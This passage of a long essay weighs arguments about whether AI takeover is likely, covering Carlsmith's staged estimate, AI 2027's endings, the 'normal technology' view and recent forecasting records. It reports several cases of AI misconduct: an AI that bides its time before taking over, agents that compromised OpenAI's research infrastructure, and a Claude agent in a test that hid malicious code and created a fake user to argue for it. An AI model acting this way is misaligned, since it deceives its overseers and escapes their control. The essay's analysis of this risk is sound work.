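If the chance of a takeover is about 0.9 on nearly every path, the overall chance is about 0.9, even though each path is very improbable. But if half the paths lead to a takeover and half do not, the outcome is as hard to predict as a coin toss. The reply therefore works only if we have reason to think most paths lead to the same outcome. The story can't provide that reason because it describes only one path.

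We have such reasons for ice and chess. Physics explains why heat flows into the ice wherever the molecules go, and chess programs have beaten people in a huge number of games. The starting position also matters a lot in chess. If Stockfish started without its queen, a grandmaster would expect to win, even though Stockfish would still play better moves.

For AI, Yudkowsky and Soares offer three general arguments: that developers grow AI systems through training without being able to choose the systems' goals, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and prevent interference, and that a superintelligence would find some way to do so. These arguments don't depend on Sable or its virus, so the reply has the right form, and it is as strong as the arguments are. The chess comparison supports only the last argument, since it assumes that the AI is already working against us.

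*AI 2027* uses a similar comparison for a different purpose. It likens forecasting the strategy of superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and gives this as a reason for its growing uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The project has run more than 30 role-playing exercises starting from that point. In some the AI follows human intentions, in others it does not, and a few lead to a world war.

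The exercises are weak evidence about the real world, because the players' own beliefs affect what happens. But they show that the authors don't think all paths from 2027 lead to extinction. If Lifland speaks for the others, the authors think paths converge after people have handed control to misaligned AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares think they converge much earlier, as soon as someone builds superintelligence with current methods.

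Optimists also make easy calls, which are claims that many paths lead to one ending. Altman wrote that some things will go badly wrong but people will learn and adjust, because society is "resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". The evidence for this is that people have adapted to earlier technologies. To rely on that evidence, we would need a reason to think that mistakes with superintelligence will be as visible and reversible as mistakes with cars or electricity.

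### Which outcome needs everything to go right?

Some people estimate the risk of an AI takeover by listing what has to happen for one to succeed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), with six steps that would all have to occur by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
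|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI that makes and carries out plans | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

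The product is about 5 percent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 percent.

Soares reviewed the report and put the total above 77 percent. In a later essay, *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022), he argued that disaster happens by default and that survival, rather than disaster, has many requirements. Roughly, the state of the world has to leave room for AI to help, someone has to solve the technical problem, and the organisation that has the AI has to use it well. If each of these had an even chance given the others, the probability of survival would be 12.5 percent.

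Yudkowsky had already coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making something look unlikely by dividing it into stages. His example was an August 2015 forecast in which Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. With an even chance at each stage, Trump's overall chance was about 2 percent, but he won the nomination. People who fill in such lists tend to avoid high probabilities, and they forget that someone who has passed four stages is probably good at passing stages. If the chance at each stage had been 80 percent, Trump's overall chance would have been 26 percent.

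This criticism also applies to Soares's list. If each of his three requirements had an 80 percent chance of being met instead of 50, the chance of survival would rise from 12.5 to 51 percent. Breaking a claim into steps also doesn't have to produce a low estimate. Other reviewers of Carlsmith's report used the same six steps, and their totals ranged from far below 1 percent to Kokotajlo's estimate of about 65 percent.

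If a step on Carlsmith's list fails, this kind of catastrophe doesn't happen, whereas if a step on Soares's list fails, it does. So we can't settle the dispute by counting steps, and have to ask what would happen after a typical failure. Suppose a company trains a system that turns out to be misaligned. If people usually notice misalignment in time and can correct it, a takeover would require a long series of unlikely events. But if the system can usually hide its misalignment, or rivals are too close behind for anyone to stop, then avoiding a takeover would require such a series.

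Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave a version of the first view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that nobody would put an AI in charge of anything important until it had performed reliably in less important jobs, so people would notice a dangerous system early. The race ending of *AI 2027* offers a possible answer, in which the AI behaves well for years because it is waiting until it can't lose, and people trust it more with each quiet week. The story shows that a good record in small jobs would not rule out a takeover, though it doesn't show that an AI is likely to behave this way.

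Recent statements from people worried about takeover mostly follow Soares. Lifland said in 2026 that the team had tried to write a slowdown ending that would still work if alignment took longer than two or three months, but had trouble making one realistic. This is better evidence than the improbability of a single rescue because the team considered several, though it may have missed some. In November, Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that he had seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone built it in 2027. He still thought it unlikely that humanity would lose control that year.

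Anyone who now regards Carlsmith's first two steps as settled should multiply only the other four, which gives about 10 percent. Most of the remaining dispute is over the steps about alignment and whether people could contain a failure.

### What a detailed story is good for

A story can show that an outcome is coherent. In *AI 2027*, the AIs get robots because two governments, each afraid of the other, waive the usual rules in special zones and let AI plan the factories there. A reader who had pictured a takeover only as robots fighting their way into government buildings can now ask how likely this route is. The slowdown ending likewise shows one way a company could discover that its best AI was lying.

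Writing a scenario out in detail also exposes assumptions that a general argument can leave vague. In *AI 2027*, one American company, OpenBrain, is well ahead of the others, and in the slowdown ending it shuts down Agent-4. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, and questions whether the shutdown would go so smoothly. *AI 2027* had invited such replies and offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios.

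A story with dates also makes predictions that people can check.

### How "AI 2027" has done so far

Kokotajlo had written a similar story in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten, it got a great deal right about the following years, but American chip controls and AI success at the game Diplomacy came sooner than he predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear. That record is some evidence of forecasting skill, but many people write forecasts and we hear mostly about the ones that were right. *AI 2027* is a less biased test because it was famous before anyone could know the results.

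The authors have graded it themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared its numbers with events and found that progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the figure to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the individual results were:

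| Prediction | Result, according to the authors |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
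| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
| China starts merging its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

AI Futures Project judged that the scenario's biggest error was about public attention. In the scenario, AI becomes a much more prominent issue. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no change, though they suspect it was the wrong survey. They also doubted that leading companies had reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by mid-2026 in the scenario.

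Independent grading would be better, but AI Futures Project does not seem to have graded its own predictions generously. It reported that averaging all 15 numerical predictions from 2025 separately would have given 75 percent. Because seven of the 15 were about computing power, it preferred a method that gave a lower score. It also marked some correct statements as easy because they were already true when it published them.

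Until the autumn, AI progress was somewhat slower than in the story. Most other forecasters had underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts had expected too little progress, that the public and skilled general forecasters had been further off, and that heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

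Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their assessment again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development.

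This is based on one measure, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that some people have begun to expect superintelligence in 2027. Other predictions can be checked at the end of December, including a 30 percent rise in the stock market during 2026 and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington.

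So far the record is good evidence that the authors understand the pace of AI development, but much weaker evidence about how the story ends. The race and slowdown endings share every event up to the committee's decision in October 2027, so a correct prediction about 2025 or 2026 was equally probable under both, and the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The pace could still matter indirectly, because fast progress leaves less time for safety work, and the authors argue that companies are not on track to align the systems they expect next year. But that is a separate argument, and a forecaster could be right about every benchmark and revenue figure and still be wrong about it.

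## Which claims about advanced AI conflict with background knowledge

Without their dates, companies and weapons, the stories about advanced AI reduce to a few short claims. We can compare these at equal grain if each covers the same period, say the next thirty years:

- Takeover: AI systems gain control over what happens on Earth, and people can't take it back.
- Good transition: AI becomes far more capable than people, who keep control of it and are much better off.
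- Normal technology: AI changes society about as much and as quickly as electricity did, and people keep control of it.

The first claim follows the definition of an AI takeover given by Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him from a lecture in Toronto in November. Christiano said that in a takeover, AI systems would "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

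These claims are not specific in the way a lottery number is, so one of them can be extraordinary only if events of that kind are rare or if it conflicts with something we know. Some writers call claims about takeover extraordinary, and others say the same of claims about safety. We should therefore ask which well-supported generalisation would have to fail for each claim to come true.

### Limits on growth

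In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad argues carefully that one claim about advanced AI is extraordinary, namely that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are vastly more intelligent than people. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and would become infinite at 18 months. By comparison, something that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

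Thorstad explains in a footnote that by "extraordinary" he means having a low prior probability. Lottery numbers have low priors too, so this alone would not show that the claim needs unusual evidence. But he also gives reasons for the low prior, and these are generalisations that rapid self-improvement might have to break:

1. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
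2. One slow part can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program can run faster and the other tenth can't, the program will never run more than ten times as fast.
3. Growth runs into physical limits, such as the supply of energy and the size of atoms.
4. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as playing chess and predicting the weather.

He also warns against extrapolating from a steep curve. A well-known model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and he cites a projection that the population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

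These generalisations are well supported, but it is less clear that self-improving AI conflicts with them. In Thorstad's own example, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving at about the same rate because companies put far more money and people into research. To offset that fall, research had to grow by only about 7 percent a year. Thorstad thinks such growth can't continue, and notes that ideas run out no matter who is looking for them. But AI systems that do research could expand it much faster than companies can by hiring people.

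Suppose each improvement lets AI systems do twice as much research per month. If the next improvement needs one and a half times as much research as the last, it will take three-quarters as long, and progress will speed up. If it needs three times as much, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so we can't predict from that generalisation alone whether progress will speed up or slow down.

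In the first case, if the first improvement took a year, all the later ones together would take only three more years, however many there were. That can't literally happen, so something would have to slow the process down. Thorstad's bottlenecks and physical limits are good reasons to expect a slowdown, but they don't show whether it would come before or after AI had become much more capable than people.

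People can also expect fast progress without expecting a curve like Bostrom's. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical criticisms, defends the milder hypothesis that technology will progress rapidly for a period once AI can contribute to AI research. Either a takeover or a good transition might need no more than this. Thorstad's generalisations count against optimistic stories too. Dario Amodei hopes for very fast progress in biology, but that would require getting past slow experiments and clinical trials, and Thorstad's figures on declining productivity are worst for drug research.

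### How quickly technology changes society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on a different generalisation, that powerful technologies take a long time to change society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and object to treating it like a separate species. They expect AI to become much more capable. But a new capability affects the world only after companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt.

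In September 2025 they restated the argument in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and gave examples of slow adoption. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 to 12 percent in a year. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

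Sam Altman and Dario Amodei hope that AI will make everyone much richer and healthier within a few years. Of the claims about advanced AI, this one conflicts most directly with background knowledge, because AI can't do it that fast if hospitals and governments change slowly.

The conflict with takeover is weaker, because the generalisation covers technologies that people choose to adopt. An AI system trying to take power wouldn't have to wait for customers such as hospitals to buy it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company uses AI in its own work, reports that OpenAI discovered in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. This incident doesn't fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, because it happened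 without any customer adopting anything.

*AI is not normal technology* makes the related objection that gradual early effects would not show that AI is like past technologies, since something quite new could also start slowly.

In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said in July that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. He doubts that one is close. In a September note, he pointed out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but the benefits to the people who use their software remain unclear. He also wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement is where people could lose control, and that regulating it would be good. His disagreement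 with people who fear a takeover is therefore partly about whether AI will reach fully autonomous self-improvement, and slow adoption by doctors is little evidence about that.

### Warnings that did not come true

David Shapiro makes a popular version of the case in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, an essay that responds to *AI 2027*. Shapiro, who used to belong to the AI safety movement, now regards "AI will probably kill everyone" as an extraordinary claim with almost no evidence. He says that after campaigners called for a six-month pause in AI research in March 2023, companies sped up instead and nothing bad happened.

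Two years without a disaster count against anyone who expected one in that time, but most warnings were about systems that did not yet exist. If one view gave a 2 percent chance of catastrophe by 2025 and a rival view gave no chance, two safe years have a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which only slightly favors the rival view.

The longer record of failed predictions has a similar weakness. Every prediction of human extinction that anyone has been able to check has failed, but nobody would be around to record a correct one. Predictions of smaller harms don't have this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, and that it had not done so in the way they feared. They also say that most observers failed to foresee some harms that did occur, such as chatbots encouraging delusions in their users. So people are bad at predicting AI's social effects, and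 their mistakes include missing real dangers as well as expecting false ones.

Shapiro also argues that today's AI is easy to correct and has good intentions. As evidence, he says that Claude and ChatGPT answer yes when asked whether they care about human life. But developers train these systems to give answers that people like, so a system would probably answer yes whether or not it would act as if it cared. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and Laplace would have treated the answer like an announcement from the man who had bet on number 79. Shapiro's own experiments are better evidence, since he found it easy to give an AI whatever values he wanted. However, he ran them on systems less capable than people, and the dispute is about systems more capable than people.

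Shapiro also objects that nobody predicted language models, so nobody can say how a future technology will go wrong. That is a reasonable point, but it is equally a reason to doubt anyone who says the technology will go right. And if people issue warnings partly because warnings make them famous, as he suspects, we should put less trust in their word alone, as we should with executives who make money from optimism. In both cases, we have to judge the arguments separately from the motives of the people making them.

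### The case that takeover is the ordinary expectation

A blog post that shares its title with So8res's 2016 essay, *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, tries to reverse the burden of proof. It starts from five axioms: AI gets better and never worse, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to align AI, resources are finite, and nobody can stop an AI smarter than people. The post concludes that AI risk is the ordinary claim and that safety is the extreme view.

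One commenter on the post replied that all rational people think their conclusions follow naturally from the evidence. By that standard, no claim would ever look extraordinary to the person making it. Another commenter argued that AI has to do roughly what users want in order to sell, so current products are already aligned well enough. This commenter anticipated the objection that such alignment may not be good enough for superintelligence, and said the objection assumes superintelligence will arrive suddenly.

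We also know some of the axioms much better than others. Resources are certainly finite, and AI has improved steadily. The conclusion depends mostly on the third and fifth axioms, which are the ones people dispute. The fifth comes close to assuming the conclusion. An optimist could write a list that sounds equally ordinary: companies want products that obey, engineers fix faults, and governments restrict dangerous machines.

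Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's rough generalisation that nature has few examples of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton compared controlling advanced AI to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. If he is right, the claim that conflicts with what we know is that the transition to advanced AI will go well, because that requires people to stay in control of something far more capable than they are.

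The best-known support for the generalisation is that humans dominate other animals. That is one case, however many species it includes, and it differs from AI in an important way, because people build AI systems, test them and decide whether to switch them on, and no other animal did this with humans. Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject the comparison because they think human power comes from tools rather than biology. AI is one of those tools, so on their view we should compare an AI system with people who have AI of their own. But this reply assumes that those people can trust their AI.

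In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), Holden Karnofsky argued more broadly that AI could lead this century to technology for settling the whole galaxy. He expected readers to object, as Hume would, that living at such an important time seems very unlikely and that Karnofsky seems much more likely to have delusions of grandeur.

Karnofsky replied that the alternatives are strange too. The view he called "conservative" is that people will settle the galaxy, but only after 500 or even 100,000 years, which still puts us at the very beginning of a timeline of billions of years. The "skeptical" view is that it will never happen. Karnofsky put the combined probability of the various reasons it might not happen at more than 50 percent, but he thought it would take "wild" confidence about technology, human choices or aliens to consider them overwhelmingly likely.

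This is a good reply to the objection that our position would be too special. If a civilisation spreads across a galaxy, some people have to live before it does, just as someone has to win a lottery. We also have evidence that we live early, since we see no sign of anyone else out there. (Some philosophers argue that being this early would itself be evidence against a large future, which is a separate dispute.)

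Karnofsky's argument does little to show that advanced AI is coming soon or that it would take over, because two views can both be strange while one is far more probable than the other. He accepts that the conservative view is less urgent for people alive today. A delay of 100,000 years is too small to see on his chart, but it is decisive for a claim about the next thirty years. A galaxy could fill up with people or with misaligned machines, so its settlement doesn't imply an AI takeover.

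### Which past cases are the right ones?

These arguments mostly differ in what they compare AI with. Takeover would be unprecedented if AI belongs in a series with electricity and the internet, but continued human control would be the exception if AI is more like the arrival of a more capable species. We again have to choose a kind, this time without a long run of drawings to help us.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a "historically grounded default". A default can settle who has to speak first in a debate, but it doesn't settle how probable the alternatives are. Suppose that takeovers happen one time in 1,000 if AI is like earlier technologies, and half the time if it is like a more capable species. Someone who is 90 percent confident in the first comparison should give takeover a probability of 5.1 percent:

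0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509

Almost all of this total comes from the comparison the person thinks is probably wrong. With 99 percent confidence in the first comparison, the total falls to 0.6 percent. With only 10 percent confidence, it rises to 45 percent, and takeover is still less likely than not. So two people can agree that AI is normal technology "by default" and disagree about the risk by a factor of eight.

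The label can also hide how much people agree on. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* questions whether "normal" is the right word for a view that seems to expect AI to match people at much of their work within a few decades. Someone else could share that expectation but call it extraordinary.

To judge whether a past regularity applies to advanced AI, we can ask what caused it and whether that cause is still present. New technology spreads slowly because people have to learn it and organisations have to change around it. This will still be true when AI companies sell to hospitals, so we should expect medical benefits to come slowly, but it doesn't apply to an AI system copying itself onto other computers. Similarly, humans came to dominate other animals partly because the animals couldn't understand what we were doing or interfere with it. Whether this applies to AI depends on whether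 people can still follow what it is doing.

### Four claims inside each outcome

Each outcome combines claims about what AI can do, what it aims at, whether people can control it and how they will respond. The evidence for each claim is different, so we can check separately whether each one conflicts with background knowledge.

| | Takeover | Good transition | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
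| Capability | AI outdoes people at most things that bring power | AI far exceeds people | AI improves, but its effects take decades |
| Goals | Some AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended | AI mostly does what people intend | AI has faults, like other products |
| Control | People can't contain those systems | People can correct or contain any faults | Ordinary safeguards are enough |
| Human response | Nobody stops in time | People slow down or prepare when they need to | Institutions adapt gradually |

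Takeover and the good transition require similar AI capabilities. Evidence that AI is improving quickly therefore makes both more likely relative to the scenario in which AI remains a normal technology, but it has little effect on their likelihood relative to each other.

Background knowledge about AI capability has changed a great deal since Thorstad wrote. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to its September account, measured how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they succeeded 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen 2026) reports that the same agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. *AI R&D-relevant model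 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026), a November report from METR, found that public models are also getting better at AI research, and that their progress is becoming harder to measure.

The claim that AI can help build better AI no longer conflicts with experience, but no one has yet observed AI doing this without people. In September, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

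METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at twice its historical rate also bears on Thorstad's argument, because he expects growth to slow. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the evidence METR had found most useful. Even if the figure is right, it covers one year, which doesn't show that the growth will last. Thorstad makes the same objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued from a single moment in the history of computing that better designers would keep producing even better machines. If the figure is right, though, it does show that Thorstad's limits had not yet taken effect.

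Forecasters have changed their minds more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey on when AI would outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work for a reasonable cost. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, said 2047.

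The same survey asked how important AI would be by 2040. Experts gave the highest probability, 35 percent, to a "technology of the century" like electricity, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, and another 35 percent to something larger, on the scale of agriculture or even the rise of humans. Their average rating had risen since the previous summer, and the superforecasters' had risen more. Both groups seem to have been too cautious about the near future. Asked for the longest software task that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, they gave medians of about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured a model at three hours and six minutes. These figures are about capability and impact, so a person could accept all of them and still think takeover very unlikely.

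Christiano's warning is more about goals and control. Field reports that he told an audience in Toronto there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He reasoned that training rewards AI for high scores, not for helping people, and that AI is learning to cheat. He described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to complete a task. When a person got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a fake user to argue on its behalf.

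The AI was trying to finish an assignment, so this isn't evidence that AI wants power. But it does mean that one part of the takeover claim, that AI will sometimes deceive people in pursuit of aims they didn't intend, can be true without contradicting any generalisation from past experience. Shapiro's statement that there is no evidence of AI being hard to align is now out of date. The opposite generalisation, that AI never does what its developers want, would be much further from the truth, since a billion people would be unlikely to use such products.

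Claims about control are harder to judge against background knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The July incident gives them some support, because OpenAI noticed the problem and shut the service down. But OpenAI also warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that safety work may not keep up. We have plenty of experience controlling software that is less capable than we are, but none controlling AI that is more capable in every respect, so neither success nor failure would contradict a generalisation that clearly covers the case. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Testing this could help settle the question, because if AI does do much better, containing a misaligned system will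 be harder than they think.

How people will respond is partly a matter of choice, and this year's evidence is mixed. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after the July incident. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules compulsory. So it is not inevitable that nobody will stop. But stopping is harder than it sounds. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power it used for models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power.

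Christiano's estimates of AI takeover risk depend on whether development slows down. He told the Toronto audience that the risk over three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and that he hopes governments will slow it down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate for next year alone as one in ten. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimates capability separately, giving a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

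If the last two figures rest on the same assumptions, they imply that such an AI would have about a 30 percent chance of taking over. Someone who accepted Christiano's view of capability, but agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that control is fairly easy, might put that chance at 3 percent. Their estimate for next year would be 1 percent, a tenth of his, even though the two agreed completely about how capable AI will be.
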